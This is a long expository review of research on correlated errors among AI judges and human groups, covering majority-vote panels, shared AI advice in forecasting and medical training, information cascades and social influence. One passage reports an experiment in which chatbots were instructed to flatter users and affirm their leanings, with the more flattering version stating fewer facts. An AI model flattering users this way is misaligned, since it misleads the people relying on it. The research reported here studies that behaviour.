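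On MNLI, the panel's vote was still about 4.5 points more accurate than the nine judges' average of 67.5%. A user could do as well or better with the best single judge, but would have to know in advance which one that was. Kohli also estimated that ten human answers to the same items are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer on those three tests was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The models were no more independent on RewardBench, which has its own fixed answers.

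In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that used AI to label products for online shops, 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members. But at a correlation of 0.34, even unlimited judges, each from a different family, would be equivalent to no more than about 2.9 independent votes.

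Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out what this means for very large committees. In their model each judge has a hidden score, part of which is common to all judges, and errs when the score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. If each judge is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the majority's error rate approaches a floor as the committee grows:

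error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai estimated ρ at about 0.58 to 0.60 for open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from different families, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 13% to 14% for an infinitely large committee, compared with 20% for one judge. Asking the same model several times helped even less, because the median correlation between its repeated answers was 1.00.

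### Hard questions or similar models

Even models that aren't similar can make mistakes on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 50% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Two models that err independently on each question would both be wrong on 13% of the test. Someone who knew only that each model was right 70% of the time overall would expect 9%, and might attribute the difference to similar training.

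In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for question difficulty in leaderboard data of the kind that Kim's and Goel's groups used. Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim's paper. The analysis used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to assign each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and to predict the chance of a right answer from the two. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

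Kohli had also allowed for difficulty, but found it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer grading of the items. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kohli called an item difficult if people disagreed about it, while Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' own errors. A question that people agree on but most models get wrong would count as easy by Kohli's method and hard by Jo and colleagues' method.

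Jo and colleagues themselves demonstrated a weakness in inferring difficulty from the models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, because the method had treated the questions they all tended to get wrong as difficult. As they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The method can't detect a similarity that all the models in a data set share. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

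They concluded that the Helm data can't settle the question because the Helm models may be too similar. The HuggingFace data are more informative because the models come from more varied developers. Those models fell into two clusters that matched their origins better than their overall accuracy or skill at particular subjects, which is evidence of real similarity.

Nine models that fail together on a hard question don't help a planner who only wants an accurate average, whatever the reason they fail. But the remedy depends on why they fail. If the evidence is misleading, adding another model, like adding another juror, helps little. A differently trained model or a person might get the answer right, though, if the models fail because their developers trained them alike.

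### Shared data, similar training and copying

The most obvious reason different models make the same mistakes is that they share an origin. On the Helm benchmark, two Llama models, one of which Meta had built from an earlier language-only model, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Such close agreement is hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions. It could be explained by one model being built from the other or trained on its outputs, though the data can't show whether either happened.

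Common descent can't explain most of the overlap, because models from the same family are often not much more alike than models from different families. In Kohli's MNLI panel, the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Li and Hai also found no clear effect of family after adjusting for capability and type of task. *SynthAVE* is the exception, as it found a larger gap between models from the same family and models from different families. A buyer who chooses models from different brands to get diversity may therefore get little of it.

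Some evidence suggests that similar training methods contribute to shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Using Mamba, a less common model architecture, didn't appear to add much diversity. Shared training data is another plausible cause because companies use much of the same public text, but none of these studies compared the models' training data. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do.

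Some shared errors look more like shared habits, such as overusing one answer. On the MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer to only 16.5% of the items. Faulty answer keys can also make models' errors appear to overlap. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, a researcher will record two identical errors. These false errors would make up a larger share of the errors recorded for better models, so faulty keys may partly explain why more accurate models appear to make more similar mistakes.

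### The newest models, and groups of people

Kim's and Goel's groups tested models that companies have since replaced. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reports measurements on newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. As observers, the models read a transcript of the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, and inferred which of two hinting conventions each player followed. The researchers counted how often three observers all inferred the wrong convention for the same player. The figures below cover players about whom the transcript contained some evidence.

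| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Different models, Claude and GPT | 20% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

Individual error fell by almost two thirds from the weakest model to the strongest, but joint failure fell by less than half. Three copies of Opus 5.5 failed together about as often as 1.11 independent observers of the same accuracy would. That figure barely changed, to 1.10, when Opus 5.5 reasoned with 13 times as much text per answer. Mixed teams failed together less often than copies of Opus 5.5, even though their members were less accurate. Mixed teams that included GPT still failed together about eight times as often as they would have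 if their errors were independent. According to Beaumaster and Schrater's difficulty model, most of the shared failures came from players who were hard for every model to read. Another part was specific to each model and grew with accuracy, and mixing models removed it.

People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed three existing datasets of human judgements: 2,571 people labelling photographs, 2,442 people naming the emotion an actor was portraying, and 6,608 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. In groups of three, everyone was wrong 39 times as often for the photographs as they would be if their errors were independent, and 2.7 times as often for the emotions and the forecasts. This ratio can be high even if people aren't very alike. If each person is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three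 will be wrong only once in 8,000 cases, so a few blurred photographs that all three mislabel are enough to multiply the rate.

Expert forecasters, like accurate models, were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Groups of three from the most accurate tenth of forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with an expected 0.15% for independent errors. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those trained differently, once the researchers adjusted for difficulty and skill. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams, though people may not have joined teams at random.

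Independence is therefore too strict a standard for judging AI, since groups of people don't meet it either. It is fairer to compare models with people. In the headline and sentence experiments, where people and models did the same task, the models were more alike than the people were. Those experiments covered a narrow range of tasks and didn't include the newest models.

### How much models still disagree

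Researchers have also worried about the opposite problem, model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models reach different verdicts on the same person. A loan or a job may then depend on which model the decision-maker happened to choose. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested for both problems with 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes. The models were measurably similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person.

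A panel of models can disagree often and still have a low effective number of independent votes, because a moderate correlation between the models' errors is enough to make most of the votes redundant. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 MNLI items. A single dissenting model can help a person who needs only one favourable decision, but in a majority vote the other models overrule it.

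Gorecki and Hardt also found that rewording the prompt produced some variety even within one model. Kohli's rewordings barely changed the effective number of votes, but all nine judges received the same new wording each time, so that experiment didn't test giving each judge a different one. *SynthAVE* suggests that doing so would have limited benefit, since adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel helped less than adding a model from a new family.

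## What shared AI advice does to people's errors

People who consult an AI model often settle somewhere between its answer and what they already thought, and few leave the decision to it entirely. When the group then votes on these answers or averages them, a planner has to worry about both the shared errors people had before they asked and those they picked up from the AI.

### Counting one opinion a hundred times

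Suppose a hundred people estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance 1. They all see the same AI forecast, whose error has variance 0.5. The AI is the better forecaster, so a sensible person leans towards it. When two estimates have independent errors, the best weights are in proportion to one over each variance, which here is 2 for the AI and 1 for the person. Each person therefore puts two thirds of the weight on the AI, and the variance of each revised estimate is:

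(1/3)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 0.5 = 1/9 + 2/9 = 0.33

Everyone's error variance has fallen from 1 to 0.33. But when the planner averages the hundred revised estimates, only the personal part of the error shrinks. The AI's part is identical in every estimate, so it stays the same size:

(1/9) × (1/100) + 2/9 = 0.22

Without the AI, the average would have had a variance of 0.01. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, fell from 1 to 0.58 for the individual but rose from 0.10 to 0.47 for the group.

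Each person in this example was right to give the AI's forecast two-thirds of the weight, because it has half the variance of a person's estimate and so counts as much as two people's estimates. But a planner who had all the original estimates and the AI's forecast separately would give the AI the weight of two people in 102, or about 2%, while the average of the revised estimates gives it 67%. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes how advice can be overrepresented in a crowd's average because it is valuable to each expert, and tests a way to correct for this.

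The loss is so large because the unaided group's average was very accurate. People's own errors usually correlate, which makes that average less accurate to begin with, so the AI does less damage. The table gives the variance of the hundred people's average at several correlations.

| Correlation of people's own errors | Without AI | Two thirds of the weight on AI | One third of the weight on AI |
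|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, giving the AI's advice two thirds of the weight harms the group's average only slightly, and above about 0.24 it helps. At that weight, the group gains if its unaided average has more than half the AI's error variance. For example, the average of three people with independent errors has a variance of 0.33, which the advice reduces to 0.26. A group of four breaks even, so overcounting is a problem only for larger groups.

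The last column is there because people usually give advice less weight than it deserves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser. Psychologists treat this as a bias because it makes individuals somewhat less accurate, but it is useful in a large group. At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight for the group is about 29%, so people who undervalue the AI's advice this much would be close to ideal members.

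All these figures are for an AI whose errors are unrelated to people's. A model trained on the same reports and newspapers its users read will probably repeat some of their mistakes. Suppose that people's errors correlate at 0.2 with each other and at 0.3 with the AI's. If people still put two thirds of the weight on the AI, the group's variance is 0.34 with advice and 0.21 without it. The advice would lower the variance only if people's errors correlated with each other at more than about 0.35.

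### A forecasting experiment

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a shared assistant harms a crowd's forecast. They had 991 people predict six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

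Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo made individuals' forecasts more accurate. On a standardised scale, the average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the well-instructed assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. The groups' median forecasts did not get worse, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The median's error was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 with the well-instructed assistant and 0.41 with the biased one.

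The assistant designed to be bad helped most because of a single question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and entered figures that were far too low, so an assistant that encouraged high numbers improved their answers. The results look different when that question is excluded.

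| Five questions, without the hash rate | Average individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Well-instructed assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The results for the biased assistant fit the pattern in the arithmetic. Its users were individually about 30% more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast was nearly twice as far off. When the researchers asked this assistant for its own forecasts, they were too high on every question, by 471% on the migrants question, so its users' errors had a common direction. The well-instructed assistant's own forecasts were closer on all six questions, and it improved the accuracy of both the individual forecasts and the median.

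Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so this result is only suggestive. The experiment had 991 people, but each group has only one median per question, so the comparison between groups also rests on just five or six results. The researchers concluded that they could reject a consistent loss of crowd accuracy and were otherwise agnostic.

### Trainees reading lung scans

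In the calculation, advice helps a group whose members already share many errors. Novices are a likely example, because they tend to fall for the same misleading cases. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. After a lecture and a short workshop on ten real cases, each trainee judged whether the nodule in each of 30 chest scans was benign or malignant. The AI, a system built to detect lung cancer, classified 25 of the 30 correctly. It outlined the nodule and gave a probability of malignancy, along with measurements such as size and density. The researchers told trainees that it could be wrong.

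In the first experiment, 336 trainees had the AI's help in the workshop, in the 30 test cases, in both or in neither, with 84 in each group. For each scan, He and colleagues then took the majority vote of every possible committee of three within each group, using the trainees' separate answers. These votes were meant to show how much a hospital would gain by combining such answers, compared with the independence benchmark. The researchers call the shortfall from that benchmark the dependence penalty.

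| AI available in | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Independence benchmark | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Test cases only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Without AI, a vote of three trainees was hardly more accurate than one trainee, because the trainees misread the same scans. With AI in the test cases, voting raised accuracy by about seven points, and the committees came within about two points of what they would have achieved if their members had made their errors independently. The committees with AI in both phases were more accurate than the AI itself, which was right on 83.3% of the scans, and they could not have been if the trainees had merely copied it.

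For each scan a trainee misread, the researchers also counted how many of the other 83 trainees had misread it too. The average was 47 without AI, 41 with AI in the workshop only, 26 with AI in the test cases only and 21 with both. Part of this decline occurred because more accurate trainees had fewer errors to share. If the errors had been scattered at random over the scans, the average would have been about 27 without AI and about 20 with AI in the test cases. The excess over chance therefore fell from about 20 people to about 5, so most of the decline came from errors being less concentrated on the same scans.

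The trainees' responses to the AI's mistakes may help explain how one shared adviser could make people's errors less alike. On the 25 scans the AI got right, trainees who had it only in the test cases disagreed with it 23% of the time. On the five it got wrong, they disagreed 67% of the time, and because there were only two possible answers, disagreeing meant being right. So the AI corrected many of the errors the trainees shared, and they usually rejected its mistakes. Under those conditions, a majority can outvote a shared adviser. The trainees may have spotted the AI's mistakes, or those five scans may have been easy for people. The unaided group's results on the same five would help show which, but the analysis of disagreements covers only trainees who had the AI.

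Having AI only in the workshop improved individual trainees a little and made the dependence penalty slightly worse. He and colleagues think the trainees had absorbed the same partial picture of what a malignant nodule looks like from the same annotated examples, and then applied it to new scans with nothing to correct it. In their second experiment, some of the 240 new trainees had the AI for the first 15 test cases and then lost it. On the last 15, which everyone read unaided, the penalty was 2.6 points for this group, 5.2 for trainees who had never had AI, and 5.8 for those who had seen the outlined nodules and probabilities only in the workshop. Trainees seem to have learned something from using the AI on real attempts that they did not learn from watching it in a workshop, and they kept some of their independence after the AI was gone.

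The experiments are a limited guide for large organisations in two ways. By the arithmetic above, a committee of three is too small to lose much from overcounting, so the same advice might still hurt a panel of fifty whose members began with more independent errors. The rise in accuracy also came with worse results for patients with cancer, for whom errors matter most. Trainees who had AI only in the test cases gave fewer false alarms, but they correctly identified about 71% of the malignant nodules, compared with 79% for trainees without AI. Trainees who had AI in both phases showed no such decline.

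### Following advice that is wrong

Unlike the trainees, who could look at the scan, the people Marcoccia and colleagues studied had almost nothing of their own to check the AI against. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. They picked details rarely written about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

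In the first experiment, people withheld judgement on 36% of questions without AI and on 6% with it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when people had access to AI.

For a group, the change in the mix of answers matters as much as the fall in accuracy. In one experiment, out of every hundred unpaid answers given without AI, about 28 were right, 40 were wrong and 32 were admissions of ignorance. With AI, 11 were right, 87 were wrong and 2 were admissions. The 28 people who were right could still have been the largest group agreeing on an answer if the 40 wrong answers were scattered guesses, but the 11 could not if most of the 87 wrong answers repeated the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't report how often wrong answers matched,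 and the AI's answers varied somewhat because people in most of the experiments saw one of three recorded replies. A planner would also lose the warning that 32 people in a hundred didn't know the answer. Giving more weight to confident members, a common way of improving a group's judgement, would make matters worse.

Paying people to be accurate helped somewhat. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, and some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. The payment doubled their accuracy from 7% to 14%, but people without AI were right 27% of the time. Participants who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often when they were paid, so some of the deference came from carelessness.

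The film experiments show what people do when the AI is wrong, but by design they can't show how often it is wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models were often right, though all of them got the hardest one wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually good. Together, the film and lung scan results suggest that a shared AI error spreads furthest when people have no evidence of their own. That is a problem for groups, because people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know.

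### Moving together towards the truth, or away from it

When advice makes people's decisions more alike, they may be converging on the right answer or on a shared mistake. The broadest evidence that convergence happens comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which a flattering chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the two sides' decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks.

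On tasks with a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill from a schedule of rates, there is good reason to think people were converging on the truth. Their accuracy improved, and they converged more in conversations where the chatbot mentioned a number close to the right one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this happens because users expect some flattery, allow for it and take the useful information from the rest. People who used AI at least weekly, and had presumably learned what to expect, converged more than people who used it less.

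But individuals can become more accurate while the group's average gets worse, as happened with the flu analysts, and the experiment didn't measure where the centre of the group went. The two sides moved by nearly equal amounts, 0.11 standard deviations down and 0.10 up, but that doesn't show that the centre stayed still in each task. Those figures are averages over thirty tasks, and "up" meant giving more to a stranger in one and forecasting a higher share price in another. A chatbot that pulled everyone too high in some tasks and too low in others would produce the same averages.

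Many of the tasks had no correct answer, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger or how much two bags of coffee are worth. People converged about as much on these as on the others. This convergence isn't a shared error, but a group may still lose something if its members' preferences become more alike, as it does when their written ideas do.

The experimenters told a second, more flattering version of the chatbot to make users feel confident in their leanings. The standard version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's side. For the more flattering version the difference was 59 points, and the convergence almost disappeared. An assistant that repeats each user's opinion back gives different people different arguments, so it adds little error that they all share. This helps a planner who averages, but the more flattering version also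 stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often.

### Whether AI errors have reached real forecasts

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns assistants at random, so it is much harder to tell where a crowd's errors came from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) investigates this with data from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and see how their forecasts turn out. Its three studies test whether different models share forecasting errors, whether the site's users have absorbed those errors, and whether people's biases have come to resemble the models'.

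For the first study, Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. These errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

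The comparison doesn't work, because the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. Imagine two people forecasting a series of coin tosses. Each knows that the chance of heads is 50%, but reports it with some private noise, typically ten percentage points, that has nothing to do with the other person's. Whenever the coin lands heads, both forecasts are too low by about 0.5, and whenever it lands tails, both are too high by about 0.5. The correlation between their errors is:

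variance of the outcome / (variance of the outcome + variance of the noise) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

These two people share no bias, and their mistakes in judgement are independent. Their correlation is still 0.96 because neither could know how the coin would land. For events with a true chance of 10%, the same noise would give a correlation of 0.90. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough on its own to conclude that the models reason alike. Interpreting it would require the same calculation for individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions, which Spiro doesn't have. Another option would be to calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no", so that the outcome doesn't vary within each group.

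Another result from the same study is better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Luck would rarely produce biases this large over 568 questions. If an analyst averaged the three models' forecasts, the result would still be about 11 points too high.

Spiro's third study gives evidence on whether AI and human errors are independent. It sorted 259 questions into five subjects and compared how much the models and the Metaculus crowd over- or underestimated on average in each. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the models' and the crowd's average errors had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for example, both overestimated by 25 points. On later questions the correlation was −0.28. Spiro infers that the models had learned biases that people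 already held. This is plausible, and it would make AI advice a poorer check on human judgement than it would be if the errors were independent.

There are too few data to support that conclusion. Each correlation is based on five points, and the point for health after the launch comes from only six questions. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to see how often chance alone produces a change as large, found that the fall from 0.87 to −0.28 was not unusual (p = 0.92). The shared outcomes are a problem here too. If several technologies happened to arrive later than anyone could have foreseen, people and models would both appear too optimistic about technology. Spiro compared a single set of model leanings with the crowd's leanings in each period, and 199 of the 259 questions came from the earlier period, so this kind of luck would raise the earlier correlation more than the later one.

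The second study tested whether AI had influenced the crowd itself. It compared the crowd's forecasts at the end of October 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, with those from February 2023 onwards, on 179 questions that were open in both periods. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts tend to move towards the truth as news comes in, and the models' answers were closer to the truth than chance. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining pull was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a ten-point gap between the crowd and the models, the crowd would have moved about 0.2 points towards the models' answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards.

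Spiro rightly treats this as a weak test. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would make the test reliable, but the standard error in the paper implies closer to 1,300. Metaculus users are also unusually hard to mislead. The crowd's Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.084, and the best of the three models scored 0.161. The site combines forecasts with a median, which a few people copying an AI would barely shift.

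The timing is a more basic problem. Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025 from three models that did not exist in February 2023. A forecaster who consulted ChatGPT that winter used an earlier model, whose errors may have been quite different. The study therefore measured the crowd's movement towards advice that nobody on the site could have received.

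## How early judgements spread and lock in

Members of a group learn from each other as well as from AI models. If ten flu analysts post their estimates on a shared page, the other ninety can read them, and it is usually sensible to consider other people's judgements. But economists have shown that a long line of sensible people can repeat a mistake made by the first one or two.

### How a cascade starts

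An information cascade occurs when people follow earlier choices and stop acting on their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a model of how cascades form. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model at about the same time.

Suppose hospital managers choose, one after another, between two bed-planning systems, A and B. One system is better, and before any trials each is equally likely to be the better one. Each manager runs a private trial, which favours the better system two times in three. Managers can see what earlier managers chose but not those managers' trial results.

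Ana chooses first. She has only her own trial to go on, and it favours A, so she chooses A. Ben sees her choice and can infer her result. If his trial also favours A, he chooses A. If it favours B, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Chloe chooses next. If Ana and Ben chose different systems, she knows that their trials disagreed and cancel out, so she follows her own trial. But if both chose A, she should choose A even when her own trial favours B. Ana's choice puts the odds that A is better at 2 to 1. Ben's choice is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. After Ana's choice, he would pick A five times in six if A is better and four times in six if B is, so his choice multiplies the odds by 5/4. Chloe's own trial halves them, which leaves odds of 2 × 5/4 × 1/2, or 5 to 4 in favour of A.

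Dev chooses after Chloe. He knows that she would have chosen A whatever her trial showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He therefore has the same reasons as Chloe to choose A, and so does everyone after him.

| Trials of Ana and Ben | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone chooses the better system |
| Ana right, Ben wrong | 2/9 | Half the time everyone chooses the better system, otherwise Chloe starts afresh |
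| Ana wrong, Ben right | 2/9 | Half the time everyone chooses the worse system, otherwise Chloe starts afresh |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone chooses the worse system |

The first two managers therefore start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, Chloe and Dev repeat the process with the same odds. After ten managers, the chance that no cascade has begun is only about 0.05%. For trials that are right with probability p, the general result is:

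P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

When p is two thirds, this comes to 2/7, or about 29%. A manager who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so a line of any length does little better than one person. If the managers had voted without seeing each other's choices, a majority of 11 would have been wrong 12% of the time, and a majority of 101 less than 0.1% of the time.

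Nobody in the line reasons badly. Chloe improves her own chances by following Ana and Ben, but this hides the result of her trial from everyone behind her. Even if a hundred managers run trials, the last one usually benefits from only about two of them.

In this model, whoever goes first has great influence. Suppose Ana's trial is right 68% of the time, slightly more often than the others', and everyone knows it. Ben should then copy her even if his trial gives a different result, and so should everyone else. The whole line is right 68% of the time, compared with 71% if Ana were no better informed than her colleagues. An AI assistant that everyone consults first could have the same effect if people know it is slightly more accurate than they are.

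Whether a wrong cascade forms depends partly on how much others can learn from each choice. A choice between A and B doesn't show how strong the evidence for it was, whereas a numerical estimate can shift slightly with each new piece of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's proof that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. Banerjee's model also has a continuous range, but people in it can still herd on a wrong choice because only the exactly right one is rewarded.

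### Breaking a cascade

A cascade rests on very little evidence, even when the agreement looks overwhelming. After Ana and Ben have both chosen A, the odds in favour of A are 5 to 2, and they stay at 5 to 2 even if a thousand managers follow. Suppose a trade magazine then publishes a test that favours B and is right 60% of the time, which is less often than any manager's own trial. The odds in favour of A fall to 5 to 3. The next manager whose trial favours B now has odds of 6 to 5 in favour of B and chooses it, so managers are acting on their own evidence again.

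Occasional public information makes a large difference over time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 people deciding in line, each with private evidence that is right 75% of the time, end up in the right cascade 81% of the time if there is no public information. An average of one public release, no more reliable than a single person's evidence, raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

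People can also abandon a popular choice quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers, where the share planting a new hybrid seed rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but by 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse. The growers may have been copying each other, but the case doesn't show how much of the rise came from copying and how much from the better yield.

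This is easier to tell in a laboratory, because the experimenters know what each person has seen. In 1997, Anderson and Holt had participants take turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Each participant privately saw one ball from the urn and knew the earlier guesses. Anderson and Holt reported that the results supported the theory well.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether people join cascades for the reason the theory gives. They found little sign that participants weighed the probabilities correctly. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better.

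That stubbornness can help a group. If Chloe follows her own trial against two earlier choices, she lowers her chance of being right from 5/9 to 4/9, but Dev learns what her trial showed, provided he knows she is following it. People who give advice less weight than it deserves help a large group in a similar way. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of research on learning from others and describes outcomes that range from efficient pooling of information to cascades, in which learning stops completely.

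### Seeing other people's estimates

Numerical estimates should reveal more than yes-or-no choices do, but sharing them can still cause problems. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for coming close. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's figures or nothing about the others, depending on the question.

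When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. By the diversity identity, most of the fall in the individuals' average squared error therefore came from this convergence. The students also became more confident, although as a group they had learned little.

Sharing information harmed anyone who used the spread of estimates to judge how uncertain the group was. The experiment didn't find that the group's estimate itself got worse, although the paper's title suggests it did. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve estimates, counted how many lay on each side of the truth, and used the smaller count as a score. A score of six meant that the truth was in the middle, and zero meant that it lay outside the whole range. Sharing information lowered the score by about one point, and by more when students saw only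 the average. A planner who asked such a group for its highest and lowest forecasts could easily get a range that left out the true figure.

The group's error did fall slightly when students saw the average, but this was probably a side effect of how the first estimates were distributed. Most were too low, while a few were enormous. For the murders question, the true figure was 198. The ordinary mean of the first estimates was 838, while the geometric mean, which limits the effect of very large numbers, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to measure the group's accuracy but showed students the ordinary mean. Because most students had started too low, moving towards that inflated average often brought them closer to the truth.

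### When influence makes the average better

Becker, Brackbill and Centola argued in 2017 that the effect of sharing estimates depends on who influences whom. In their online experiment, described in a Penn Engineering article, more than 1,300 people estimated such things as the number of calories in a plate of food. Some were placed in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others in networks of the same size where one person was connected to everyone else. A control group had no contacts.

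In the simplest model of social influence, people in an equal network converge on the average they started with. Becker and colleagues found that the average improved, because more accurate people moved less towards the others. Suppose two people guess 400 and 700 calories for a meal that contains 650, so their average is 550. If the first moves halfway to the other's figure and the second moves only a tenth of the way, their new guesses are 550 and 670, which average 610.

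A person at the centre of a network can override this process, because everyone moves towards that person's guess. According to Centola, these opinion leaders more often made the group worse than better. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) states that, in general, a centralised network improves only if its central member pulls the average towards the truth.

The improvement in equal networks may not be reliable, because it depends on accurate people being harder to sway. In a follow-up experiment with financial forecasts, groups converged on the average of their independent estimates, so the group average did not improve. Individuals still became more accurate, as they usually do when estimates converge.

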